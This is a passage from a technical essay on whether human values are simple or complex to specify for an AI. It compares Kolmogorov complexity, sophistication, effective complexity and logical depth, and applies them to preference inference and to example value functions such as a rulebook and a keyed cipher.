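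Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They considered an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. The observer has nothing more to learn by watching, but still has to split π into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action's value to the person in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behavior if p(R) = π.

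Suppose a friend offers Ana a cigarette every morning and evening. She always refuses in the morning and smokes in the evening. At least five pairs are compatible with this behavior.

| Planner | Reward | What an AI maximizing the reward would have Ana do |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does what she wants in the morning and the opposite in the evening | Refusing is better at both times | Refuse both times |
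| Ana does the opposite of what she wants in the morning and what she wants in the evening | Smoking is better at both times | Smoke both times |
| Ana always does what she wants | Refusing is better in the morning, smoking in the evening | Carry on as before |
| Ana always does the opposite of what she wants | Smoking is better in the morning, refusing in the evening | Smoke in the morning and refuse in the evening |
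| Ana refuses in the morning and smokes in the evening, whatever she wants | Nothing matters | Anything |

A smoker's actions are the same whether she wants to quit but gives in when she is tired, or wants to smoke but feels too embarrassed to do it before work.

Leaving out ties, there are four possible rewards, since either action could be better at each time of day, and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For any given reward, exactly 4³ = 64 of them produce Ana's behavior. Someone who initially considered all planners equally likely would therefore learn nothing about what she wants. The same is true in general, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. More observations can't resolve this uncertainty about the reward, though they can resolve some uncertainty about the goals of an agent known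 to be perfectly rational.

The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't rule out the last three pairs in the table, which they call degenerate. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get π from it in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π:

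K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

Building the degenerate pairs from π is just as easy. For example, one pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the highest reward available. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore at most K(π) plus a constant, and no compatible pair can be simpler by more than a fixed number of bits. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these steps take only short programs. As with the instruction GOOD, someone could design a language in which the true pair had a one-character name.

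A further problem is that the first two pairs in the table have almost the same complexity, although their rewards are exact opposites. One pair reverses the sign of the other's reward and has the planner reverse it back, so the behavior stays the same and the two programs differ by only a couple of minus signs. In physics, this difference would be harmless because both theories would make the same predictions. But an AI that infers human values keeps the reward and discards the planner, so the minus signs no longer cancel.

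### How much the right split adds

So far, Occam's razor gives something close to a tie. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgments about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate ones. The chain rule helps to show what this means. Since π follows from any compatible pair,

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R|π)

The last term is close to zero for the degenerate pairs but, they argue, large for the reasonable pair, even though π covers everything the person would ever do.

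They give three reasons. First, a reasonable pair contains a lot of numerical detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to reproduce the exact size of this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people who gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any split therefore contains information about whoever made it. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for making the split.

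Armstrong and Mindermann present this conclusion as a conjecture, and the first and third reasons give it little support. Human behavior is itself very complex, so π may already contain the detail about biases. If the shortest program for π computes behavior from the person's real reward and real biases, then the reasonable pair is no more complex than π, and K(p, R|π) is close to zero. The long search is weak evidence of complexity, because people also spent thousands of years without finding the laws of motion, which are simple.

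The disagreements about rationality are better evidence, because they suggest that behavior alone doesn't determine how to separate the planner from the reward. However, what people would say about one another's mistakes is also part of their behavior, so a program could base the separation on their answers. It would have to specify whose answers count and how to ask the questions, since even the order of the questions can change the answers. Specifying this might take far fewer bits than specifying the values themselves.

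Even if the conjecture is false, the near tie remains. An AI that relied on simplicity alone would have at most a few bits of reason to prefer Ana's real wishes to their opposite, and its choice could depend on the programming language.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards and rationality that people didn't learn from observation. When D is a record of behavior, K(V|D) has to include the information needed to state these assumptions.

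The most common one in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better actions more often but not always. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Then

R(refuse) − R(smoke) = ln(P(refuse) / P(smoke))

If Ana refused on 73% of evenings, refusing would be worth about 1 unit more than smoking. This assumption rules out the reversed reward, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. If Ana wanted to quit but gave in on 73% of evenings, the formula would imply that she preferred to smoke.

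Other methods allow for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behavior. Researchers can also learn the planner from tasks where they already know the reward. For example, an experimenter could pay Ana to refuse sweets. If she took the money in the morning but not in the evening, this would support the idea that she wants to quit smoking and gives in when tired, but only if she wanted the money and made decisions about sweets and cigarettes in the same way.

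Changing the measure of simplicity helps much less. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because a planner that always outputs π takes hardly longer to run than π itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, since each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest could still pass.

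A brain scan could leave a smaller K(V|D) than a record of behavior, because it could help distinguish motives that lead to the same action. In another of their examples, Alice has strong cards in a poker game and calls, which ends the hand. She may have called because her cards made a win likely and she wanted the money, or because Bob's confidence made her expect to lose and she wanted to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same action, but through different computations. To tell them apart from a scan, the program would need to know which activity in Alice's brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

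### Which quantity fits which task

K(V) is the right measure when a programmer has to write down human values by hand for a machine that will learn nothing more about people, as in Arbital's thesis. K(V|D) is the right measure when a builder can give the machine data about people and needs only to specify how to find their values in it. For a trained system, we should compare K(V|W) with the complexity of the simplest rival goal that does equally well in training.

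A large K(V) is therefore no evidence that values are hard to specify given data about humans. Showing that would require an estimate of K(V|D) for the data a builder has, and the estimates so far are very rough. Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits applies if a world model already contains the right concept. If the data are only a record of behavior, the program also has to include enough normative assumptions to separate wants from mistakes, and nobody knows how many bits those would take.

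## Sophistication and the structured part of a description

K gives its highest scores to strings with no pattern. Goertzel (1992), in *Measuring Static Complexity*, objected that a person or a tree is surely more complex than a random sequence, although K ranks the random sequence higher. *The problem of Sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans) gives the example of television, where white noise is the most complex broadcast possible by this measure, but nobody would watch it for long.

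The objection matters for values because much of a description of them can be noise. When distractions such as the smell of bread flipped 1% of the verdicts, describing those flips took 81,000 of the resulting 89,000 bits. Sophistication is meant to count only the structured part of the description.

### Two-part descriptions

*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) uses a biased coin to show how to split a description in two. Suppose a coin lands heads two times out of three, and someone records a million flips. The first part of the description gives the number of heads, which takes about 20 bits. The second part gives the record's position in an ordered list of all sequences with that many heads. The list has about 2⁹¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ sequences, so the position takes about 918,000 bits. Very probably, no program that produces the record is much shorter than this description.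 The first part is the model, which contains the only regularity in the record, and the second part is the data.

Any finite set S that contains x can serve as a model. Describing the model takes K(S) bits, and giving the position of x in the set takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. The set of all million-bit strings takes very few bits to describe but leaves a million bits of data. The set that contains only x leaves no data, but describing it takes about K(x) bits.

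In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a function that shows the whole trade-off, now called the structure function. For each number k, it gives the fewest bits of data that a model of at most k bits can leave:

Φ(k) = the smallest log₂|S| for any S that contains x and has K(S) ≤ k

The sum k + Φ(k) can't fall much below K(x), because the model and the data together make a program for x. As k increases, the sum eventually falls to about K(x). The smallest k at which this happens is the size of the simplest model that captures all the regularities in x. Beyond that point, each bit added to the model saves only one bit of data. According to a survey quoted by Semenov and colleagues, such a model of the Mona Lisa would describe the painting up to its brush strokes.

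### Koppel's measure

Moshe Koppel turned the idea into a numerical measure in the 1980s. In *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, he writes that sophistication formalizes "the amount of planning which went into the construction of the string". Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified the definition, and *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses the simplified version.

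First choose a significance level c, the number of bits by which a description may exceed the shortest one. Then consider every program p and data d that meet three conditions:

- p prints x when it receives d.
- p halts on every possible input.
- The combined length of p and d is at most K(x) + c.

The sophistication of x at level c, written soph(x, c), is the length of the shortest such p.

Without the second condition, p could be a general interpreter that runs any program it receives, and d could be the shortest program for x. Every string would then have the same low sophistication. The condition excludes this interpreter because it runs forever on some inputs.

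For a string of 8,000 coin flips, p can be a program that prints its input, and d can be the flips themselves. The program takes only a few bits, so the sophistication is close to zero. For a million ones, p can print the ones without any data, and p is short because K(x) is small. Both strings have low sophistication, although the coin flips have a high K.

### What a highly sophisticated string contains

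To score high, a string needs a long model that extra data can't replace. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) prove in *Algorithmic statistics* that such strings exist. Their proof starts with all models of at most k bits that list no more than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻² strings each. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ of these models, so they cover less than half of the strings of length n. Let x be the first string they miss. Any model of at most k bits that contains x then needs more than n − k − 2 bits of data to pick out x.

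However, K(x) is only about k. A program can find x from a list of which programs of up to k bits halt, and it can compute that list from the number that halt, which takes about k bits to write. If k is n/3, every model of up to k bits leaves about 2n/3 bits of data, even though x has a description of only about n/3 bits in total. The sophistication of x is therefore above n/3. A refinement of this argument gives a lower bound much closer to the maximum. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) cites proofs that some strings of length n have a sophistication of at least n − c, minus a multiple of log n.

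Antunes and colleagues report that strings of near-maximal sophistication encode answers to the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. Their theorem linking sophistication to running time helps to explain this. Every nearly shortest program for such a string runs longer than any halting program that is noticeably shorter than the string. Someone who had the string could run all programs up to length K(x) + c side by side until one printed it. If any of these programs was noticeably shorter than the string and still running at that point, it would never stop.

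Nobody can prove that a particular string has large sophistication. A string's sophistication can't be much greater than its K, so Chaitin's limit on proving lower bounds for K applies to sophistication too. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

### Choosing the significance level

Suppose the shortest description of a string has 350 bits, made up of a 250-bit program and 100 bits of data. Another description has a 50-bit program and 310 bits of data, or 360 bits in total. The string's sophistication is 250 at c = 0 but 50 at c = 10. (The example adapts one of Goertzel's.)

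The change can be far larger. Antunes and colleagues proved that for any large c, the sophistication of infinitely many strings falls by at least three quarters of the string's length when c rises to c + e log c, where e is a fixed number. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c, not a single number.

Antunes and Fortnow had tried to avoid this with a measure they called coarse sophistication, which adds the excess length to the score as a penalty. But a slight change in the penalty's weight can also change the result drastically. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) proposes a version with no parameter.

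The choice of programming language causes a similar problem. Changing the language alters K by at most a constant, but Bloem and colleagues point out in *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) that a constant can be enough to push a model over the limit of K(x) + c. In some languages, only the set containing x alone qualifies, so sophistication equals K. In others, one fixed model qualifies for nearly every string. The paper suggests that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively.

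For human values, nobody knows K(V) to within a megabyte, so nobody could tell which descriptions come within a few bits of the shortest.

### Why values from a random history score low

Even with an agreed language and significance level, sophistication would probably be low for any values that came from simple laws and a lot of chance.

Suppose a 2,000-bit program lists 2ᵐ different strings, and one of them, x, is picked at random. By the same counting argument as for the 1,000-byte strings,

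the probability that K(x) < m − b is less than 1 in 2ᵇ

A two-part description of x needs 2,000 bits for the list and m bits for the position of x in it. Unless x is a rare exception, this total is at most 2,000 + b bits longer than K(x). If b = 20, the chance of an exception is less than one in a million, and any other x has a sophistication of at most about 2,000 bits at a significance level of about 2,020. This bound doesn't depend on m, so x could contain a trillion random bits and still have a sophistication of at most about 2,000 bits.

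Vereshchagin and Shen prove the same kind of result when the strings aren't equally likely, for any probability distribution with a short program, replacing m with log₂(1/P(x)). They also show that much less slack is enough. For a string of length n, some model of about the same size comes within b + O(log n) bits of K(x).

In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied this reasoning to physics. He wanted a measure that is high when coffee and milk are half mixed and low before and after. Sophistication doesn't behave this way. A short program can list every state the cup could be in after t steps, given only the starting state, the laws of motion and the number t, which takes about log₂ t bits to write. The actual state is almost always a typical member of that list, so its sophistication stays low throughout.

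The same is true of the universe if its laws and starting state are simple. About 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times, extremely short units used in physics, have passed since the Big Bang, and that number takes only about 200 bits to write. To get human values, we need another program that extracts people's verdicts from a simulated history. Vereshchagin and Shen's results imply that this step raises the bound by roughly the length of that program, provided it always halts.

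If human values came from short physical laws plus historical accidents, their sophistication is small, however many bits they contain. For example, if people care about friendship because of a chance mutation in some early primate, that mutation would count as data rather than structure.

The derivation assumes, among other things, that the laws give probabilities a program can compute in a finite time. This assumption can be relaxed, since Vereshchagin and Shen show that even a random process that might never finish has at most about a 1 in 2ᵃ chance of producing a string that needs a model longer than *a* bits, up to a factor that grows as a power of the string's length.

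The program that reads off the verdicts must also be short. It has to find people in a simulated universe and work out what they value, and nobody knows how to write it. If it were a million bits long, the derivation would show only that the sophistication of values is at most about a million bits.

Finally, our history must not be one of the exceptions. We could only find ourselves in a history that produced people, and such histories may be rare. If only one history in 2¹⁰⁰ produces people, the chance of an exception among them could be up to 2¹⁰⁰ times higher. Raising b from 20 to 120 allows for that and adds only 100 bits to the slack. Some slack is essential, because the derivation proves nothing at c = 0.

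### The rulebook as data

The 8,000-bit rulebook has low sophistication for a similar reason. Let p be an interpreter that reads any 8,000 bits as 200 rules of 40 bits each and prints the million verdicts that follow from them. It halts on every input. If d is the actual rules, the combined length of p and d is about K(x). The rulebook's sophistication is therefore at most the length of the interpreter, which doesn't include the rules and is the same for all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible rulebooks.

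Adding the distractions makes the problem clearer. Suppose the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, and a person who judges by the rulebook gets 10,000 of the million verdicts wrong. Four possible models of that person's verdicts are:

| Model | Bits in the model | Bits of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any million verdicts | About 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Any rulebook, with any 10,000 errors | 2,000 | 89,000 | 91,000 |
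| This rulebook, with any 10,000 errors | 10,000 | 81,000 | 91,000 |
| Exactly these verdicts | 91,000 | 0 | 91,000 |

Someone separating the person's principles from the distractions would choose the model with this rulebook and any 10,000 errors. Sophistication selects the model that allows any rulebook, because it is the smallest one with a total of 91,000. The structure function doesn't separate the principles from the distractions either. It falls steeply until the model contains the interpreter. After that, each bit added to the model removes one bit from the data, whether the added bit describes a rule or an error.

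Bloem and colleagues found a more general version of this problem. They give the general interpreter a time limit, so that it always halts and therefore qualifies as a model. The limit is the Ackermann function of the input program's length. This function grows so fast that no realistic computation would reach the limit. For any ordinary string, p can be this interpreter and d can be the shortest program for the string. Once c is large enough to cover the interpreter's length, no ordinary string can have a sophistication above that length. In a broadcast, for example, the dialogue and plot twists that make it interesting all count as data.

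This argument needs no assumptions about physics or chance. It applies to human values as long as their shortest program finishes within the limit, so values could have high sophistication only if producing them from any short description took an absurd amount of computing.

### Proposed repairs

One repair addresses a different fault, which Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate with an old, scratched recording. A model of the recording can be as short as possible and still contain almost nothing except information about which programs halt, although we might hope the best model would be the original sound and the data would be the scratches. Two unrelated recordings could even have models that contain the same information.

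Researchers exclude such models by requiring that some short program turn x into its model and halt on every input. The length of the shortest such program is the total conditional complexity of the model given x. For the recording, such a program would remove the scratches.

The repair doesn't help with the rulebook, because a 2,000-bit program can ignore x and print the model that allows any rulebook. Antunes and colleagues note that some random experiments produce strings with high sophistication under the stricter definition with non-negligible probability. But that can't happen if a short program that always halts can compute the experiment's probabilities, because that program provides a simple model that meets the new requirement. The derivation for values that come from physical laws and accidents therefore still works.

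Limits on running time help more. Aaronson suggested measuring the length of the shortest fast program that produces random samples from a set containing x. The set must be one where no fast program can use such samples to describe x much more briefly than by its position in the set. A sampling program with unlimited time could simulate the laws of physics from the beginning, and the measure would again be no more than about log t. If the program describing x had unlimited time, it could exploit tiny flaws in the samples, and the measure would probably keep rising even after the coffee had fully mixed. Aaronson conjectured that with both limits, the measure would rise and fall as the coffee mixed, but had no proof.

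With these limits, a model of human values can't simulate the universe from the Big Bang, because that would take too long. It would need to capture whatever regularities in people's judgments a fast program can use, and describing those might take many bits. The rulebook's score still stays low, because any reasonable time limit allows the interpreter. An ordinary computer can check 200 rules against a million outcomes in seconds.

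Another option, which Aaronson later discussed in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, is to blur the fine detail and then measure the ordinary K of what remains. For the distracted judge, we could average the verdicts over many days, with and without the smell of bread. If the errors differed from day to day, the result would have a K of about 8,000 bits plus a short program, as it should. But someone has to decide what to average over, and therefore which influences on a verdict to treat as irrelevant.

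### How the five value functions score

As before, a short program means roughly 2,000 bits or less. The significance level is high enough to allow the models described here.

| Value function | Approximate K | Sophistication | What counts as data | Sophistication with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond rule | A short program | A short program at most | Nothing | A short program at most |
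| Random table | 8,000 bits plus a short program | A short program at most | The coin flips | A short program at most |
| Rulebook | 8,000 bits plus a short program | A short program at most | The 200 rules | A short program at most |
| Keyed cipher | 128 bits plus a short program | A short program at most | The key | A short program at most |
| Replayed history | A short program | A short program at most | Nothing | Unknown |

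Without a time limit, sophistication doesn't distinguish the five. It excludes the distractions, as a good measure should, but it also excludes the rules. A builder who had only the model of the rulebook would know that the values consisted of 200 rules, but not what any of them were. Low sophistication is therefore no evidence that values are easy to specify. It is also hard to see how values could have high sophistication, since they would have to contain a great deal of information about which programs halt.

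Two-part descriptions are more useful when one model has to explain several people's verdicts, a setting that Vereshchagin and Shen mention but do not apply to values. Suppose ten people judge by the same rulebook, and each makes 10,000 errors of their own. We state the model once and then give each person's data separately. If the model contains only the interpreter, each person's data has to include the rules again, and the total is 2,000 + 10 × 89,000 = 892,000 bits. If the model also contains the rules, the total is 10,000 + 10 × 81,000 = 820,000 bits. Including the rules in the model makes the total description 8,000 bits shorter for two people, and the difference grows with each person added.

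The smallest model that keeps the total low now has about 10,000 bits. It includes every rule and none of the random errors. It would also include the random table's coin flips if all ten people shared them. This result depends on keeping each person's data separate, because otherwise the rules could be moved back out of the model and into shared data.

This version measures what people's judgments have in common. If the smell of bread makes everyone more lenient, the model includes that leniency as an extra rule. If only one of the ten people cares about wilderness, that value counts as data, along with that person's mistakes.

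## Effective complexity and the choice of what counts as noise

Sophistication fails on the rulebook because nothing in its definition requires the model to include the rules. Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in the 1990s, lets an observer add that requirement. Informally, it is the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, and they think it comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by complexity. *Simplicity and Complexity* (Gell-Mann, 2001) gives the US tax code and novels with many characters and subplots as examples.

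### Total information and typicality

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, gave the idea an exact definition. The model is now a probability distribution E over strings. They compare the string x to a scientist's data and E to a theory that might explain the data. A good theory should be short, and it should not allow too many other results. Both requirements favor a low total information:

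Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

Here K(E) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities in E. The entropy H(E) is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify one string drawn from E.

A short, precise theory can still be wrong, so x must also be typical for E. This means that the probability of x is not much lower than that of the strings E usually produces:

−log₂ E(x) ≤ (1 + δ) H(E)

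where δ is a small tolerance. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among distributions for which x is typical and whose total information is at most K(x) + Δ. The slack Δ does the same job as the significance level in sophistication.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a record of a million flips contains exactly 900,000 heads and no other pattern. K(x) is then about 469,000 bits. Four theories of the record are:

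| Theory | K(E) | H(E) | Total information | −log₂ E(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | A few dozen bits | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A coin with 90% heads | A few dozen bits | 469,000 | 469,000 | 469,000 |
| A coin with 99% heads | A few dozen bits | 81,000 | 81,000 | 677,000 |
| Always exactly this record | 469,000 bits | 0 | 469,000 | 0 |

The 99% coin has the lowest total information, but the record isn't typical for it, because encoding the record with that coin's probabilities takes 677,000 bits, far above the coin's entropy of 81,000 bits. The fair coin has too much total information. The other two theories qualify, and the 90% coin has a much shorter description, so the effective complexity is the length of that description, a few dozen bits. Ay and colleagues proved that if δ is small, no distribution for which x is typical can have total information far below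 K(x), so typicality rules out every theory like the 99% coin.

### Why most strings come out simple

Ay and colleagues also proved that random strings score low, as they do under sophistication. The distribution that gives every n-bit string the same probability takes only about log₂ n bits to specify. For the random table's 8,000 coin flips, that is about 13 bits plus a small overhead.

Some n-bit strings provably have an effective complexity close to n. Like highly sophisticated strings, they are atypical members of every simple set that contains them, and they almost never arise by chance.

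Gell-Mann and Lloyd had gone further, writing that "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010), in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, quote this remark and prove a weaker statement about stationary processes, which are random processes whose probabilities don't change over time. If the slack can be some small fixed fraction of the output's length n, almost every long output of such a process has an effective complexity of only about log₂ n, even if no program can compute the probabilities.

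For a string of a million verdicts, a slack of 1% would be 10,000 bits, more than the whole 8,000-bit rulebook. A low score therefore reveals very little about how complicated the string's source is. Ay and colleagues suggest adding constraints to remedy this.

### Constraints and frozen accidents

A constraint limits which distributions can count as theories of x. Ay and colleagues give the example of the fine-structure constant, which is about 1/137 and sets the strength of electromagnetism. A scientist who finds this value important will accept only theories that predict it. Another scientist may treat it as an accident and also accept theories that do not predict it. The first scientist will tend to find a higher effective complexity for the same universe. Constraints never lower effective complexity, because they only remove candidate theories.

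Gell-Mann (1996), in *Plectics*, traces all regularities to the fundamental laws, which are simple, and to frozen accidents, which are chance events with many lasting consequences. For example, Henry VIII became king of England because his older brother Arthur died, and that death led to all the coins, charters and history books that mention Henry, and to every later monarch. Living things use right-handed sugars, apparently because an early ancestor happened to. For Gell-Mann, the accumulation of such accidents gives the world its effective complexity.

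Without constraints, the formal definition doesn't support him. If the laws of nature made left-handed and right-handed sugars equally likely, specifying the handedness would add one bit to the theory and remove one bit of entropy. The definition then selects the shorter theory, as it does with the rules in the rulebook, so the handedness counts as noise no matter how many organisms inherited it. If we require every history in the distribution to have right-handed sugars, the bit moves from H(E) to K(E).

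Much of what people value may consist of frozen accidents. Suppose that recording which experiences humans find beautiful takes 500 bits, and that evolution could equally well have produced any of the 2⁵⁰⁰ alternatives. The total information is the same whether those bits are counted as entropy or as part of the theory. A physicist looking for general laws of life would count them as entropy, but people who want their descendants to live among beautiful things would insist on a theory that gets all 500 right.

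### Whether the choice is subjective

In his lectures, Gell-Mann illustrates effective complexity with three neckties, from simple stripes to an elaborate hand-painted design, and ignores any soup stains. He admits that a dry cleaner might treat the pattern as incidental and the stains as the regularity that matters. *Measuring complexity* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that Gell-Mann and Lloyd called the measure subjective because the observer decides what counts as regular, which leads to the objection that it describes the observer as much as the object.

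One reply is that minimizing total information leaves the observer less to decide. *A Measure of Classicality* (2021) says that this makes effective complexity "less subjective", and *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) describes the further step of choosing the shortest model among those with the lowest total. This works well for the coin, because observers can reject the fair coin as an explanation without considering their own interests. But for the sense of beauty, choosing the shortest model means agreeing with the physicist and discarding all 500 bits. The effective complexity would be more objective, but an AI built from that model would lack information about what people find beautiful.

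A better reply is that any measure of structure needs a purpose. Once the dry cleaner has said which features of the stains to keep, other people can calculate the same figure if they use the same programming language and the same Δ. The statistician Cosma Shalizi complains in his online notebook *Complexity Measures* (1999) that most such measures are "almost never related to any other variable" and so are not part of any theory. A purpose supplies the other variable. If the aim is an AI whose verdicts match ours, a detail matters when losing it would change a verdict.

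### Whether the argument is circular

This reply raises a problem for anyone who wants to measure values before knowing what they are. LessWrong's page *Value-laden* describes an AI that is supposed to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably wouldn't matter much, but a 5% rise in serotonin might matter a great deal if it changed the patient's emotions. An AI could predict both changes perfectly and still not know which one people would call important, because that depends on what they care about. By the same reasoning, anyone who decides which details of human nature to discard as noise is already using human values.

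A theorem by Ay and colleagues shows that a broad class of constraints can raise the upper bound on an incompressible string's effective complexity by at most about K(C), the length of the shortest program that checks whether a string satisfies the constraint. This holds when the string itself satisfies the constraint and the slack covers that amount. To add 8,000 bits to such a string's score, the constraint must therefore contain about 8,000 bits. Someone who wrote that constraint by hand would already have written down whatever it was meant to preserve.

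But the observer doesn't have to write it out by hand. In physics, a constraint often requires a theory to give roughly the right value for a measurable quantity, such as the temperature of a gas. The physicist chooses to measure temperature, and the gas determines the reading.

The rule "keep whatever changes a verdict" can work the same way. Let x be a complete description of someone's brain, and let V be the million verdicts the brain would give. The constraint is that every brain in the distribution must give the verdicts V. An observer can impose this without knowing V, as long as they can read verdicts from a brain.

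Under this constraint, the effective complexity of the brain is close to K(V). It can't be much lower, because a program for the distribution could find any brain in it and print that brain's verdicts. It also needn't be much higher. Suppose the physicist's theory is a list of equally likely brains, and one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them gives the verdicts V. Keeping only those brains lowers the entropy by 8,000 bits. It raises K(E) by no more than about 8,000 bits, because a code that gives common strings of verdicts shorter names can identify V in about that many. The sum of K(E) and the entropy barely changes, so the shortened list still qualifies as a theory. The effective complexity is therefore at most about K(V) plus the length of the physicist's theory and of the program that reads the verdicts, and everything else in the brain counts as noise.

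So the circularity is a serious problem for a programmer who has to write the constraint without access to people, but much less of one for someone who can study them. This is again the difference between K(V) and K(V|D), where the data D is the brain.

*The information bottleneck method* applies a similar idea to compression, shrinking one variable, X, while preserving as much information as possible about another variable, Y, that defines what is relevant. Older methods measure the loss by the distance between the original and the compressed version. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of inverting an image's pixels, which produces a huge distance by many natural measures but often loses no relevant information. For values, X could be an outcome and Y the verdict on it. However, the smallest summary that preserves a yes-or-no verdict is the verdict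 itself, which takes at most one bit. The method measures that bit but not the length of the rule that produces it, so it could give the diamond rule and the rulebook the same score.

### Verdicts that people would disown

The constraint to keep whatever changes a verdict isn't completely neutral, because the smell of bread changes verdicts too. We could relax it and keep only the usual verdict on each outcome over, say, 100 days, but this would remove only random errors. To remove a leniency that the smell of bread always causes, we would need a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. So we have to put some values into the constraint ourselves, though perhaps far fewer than we would get from using it.

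The constraint also depends on the list of outcomes. *Value-laden* gives the example of a cryonically suspended brain, which on many simple measures resembles a rock more than a person. If no outcome on the list involved such a brain, a theory could discard whatever makes us object to harming it and still satisfy the constraint.

The page suggests deliberately drawing the boundary too widely. The AI would cure cancer with as few side effects of any kind as possible, and check the remaining ones with its operator. "Any side effect" is easier to specify than "any bad side effect", just as a library of all possible books takes less information to describe than a library with one particular book. The equivalent for measuring values is to keep every verdict, including the effects of bread. The score may be too high, but it leaves out nothing that affects the listed outcomes.

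### How the value functions score

The table applies these constraints to the five value functions and to two versions of the rulebook with distractions. In one, random errors change 1% of each day's verdicts. In the other, the smell of bread has a constant effect that one extra 40-bit rule can describe. A short program again means roughly 2,000 bits or less. The slack is large enough to allow the simplest models.

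| Value function | No constraints | Keep every verdict from one day | Keep the usual verdict on each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond rule | A short program at most | A short program | A short program |
| Random table | A short program at most | 8,000 bits plus a short program | 8,000 bits plus a short program |
| Rulebook | A short program at most | 8,000 bits plus a short program | 8,000 bits plus a short program |
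| Rulebook with random errors | A short program at most | 89,000 bits plus a short program | 8,000 bits plus a short program |
| Rulebook with constant leniency | A short program at most | 8,040 bits plus a short program | 8,040 bits plus a short program |
| Keyed cipher | A short program at most | 128 bits plus a short program | 128 bits plus a short program |
| Replayed history | A short program at most | A short program | A short program |

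Without constraints, effective complexity scores are as uninformative as sophistication scores. If we keep every verdict, only the distribution that always produces x remains, so effective complexity becomes ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. Keeping the usual verdicts works best of the three because it counts all the rules and none of the random errors, but it amounts to the blurring that Aaronson suggested.

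The constraints do little to show how hard the cipher is to specify. In a Web of Stories interview, *Simplicity and complexity. Complex adaptive systems*, Gell-Mann describes someone who takes the second million bits of pi for a random string until a hint reveals that they have a very short description. The bits have low effective complexity with or without the hint. Similarly, the cipher's verdicts have a low unconstrained score whether or not we know the key, and their constrained score is the same as K's.

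Gell-Mann's other example in the interview is the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which seem to follow a great many rules. Physicists believe that two simple theories predict them all, but in 1997 the calculation was too long for anyone to have done it. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) criticizes effective complexity because highly organized objects can score low when their organization comes from a long computation. The replayed history is such an object, and constraints can't correct its low score, because they can never raise effective complexity above K(x) plus the slack.

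## Logical depth and the computing time behind values

In their basic forms, K, sophistication and effective complexity don't count how long the replayed history would have to run. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM, proposed a measure that counts little else. The logical depth of a string x at significance level c is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one:

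depth(x, c) = the smallest time(p) for any program p that prints x and has at most K(x) + c bits

Time here means the number of steps on some fixed machine.

Semenov and colleagues quote Bennett's first attempt at defining depth, which was the running time of the shortest program. This definition is unstable because a slightly longer program may run much faster. Suppose the shortest program for x has 1,000 bits and runs for a billion years, while another has 1,003 bits and runs for a second. If c is the number of extra bits allowed, the depth of x is a billion years at c = 0 and one second at c = 3.

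Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, treats the programs that print an object as rival explanations of its origin. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation, so its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A program that can be compressed by s bits contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions. Bennett therefore calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. The sequence of bases in a DNA molecule is most probably the product of a very long evolution, because any shorter history would require too many ad hoc assumptions.

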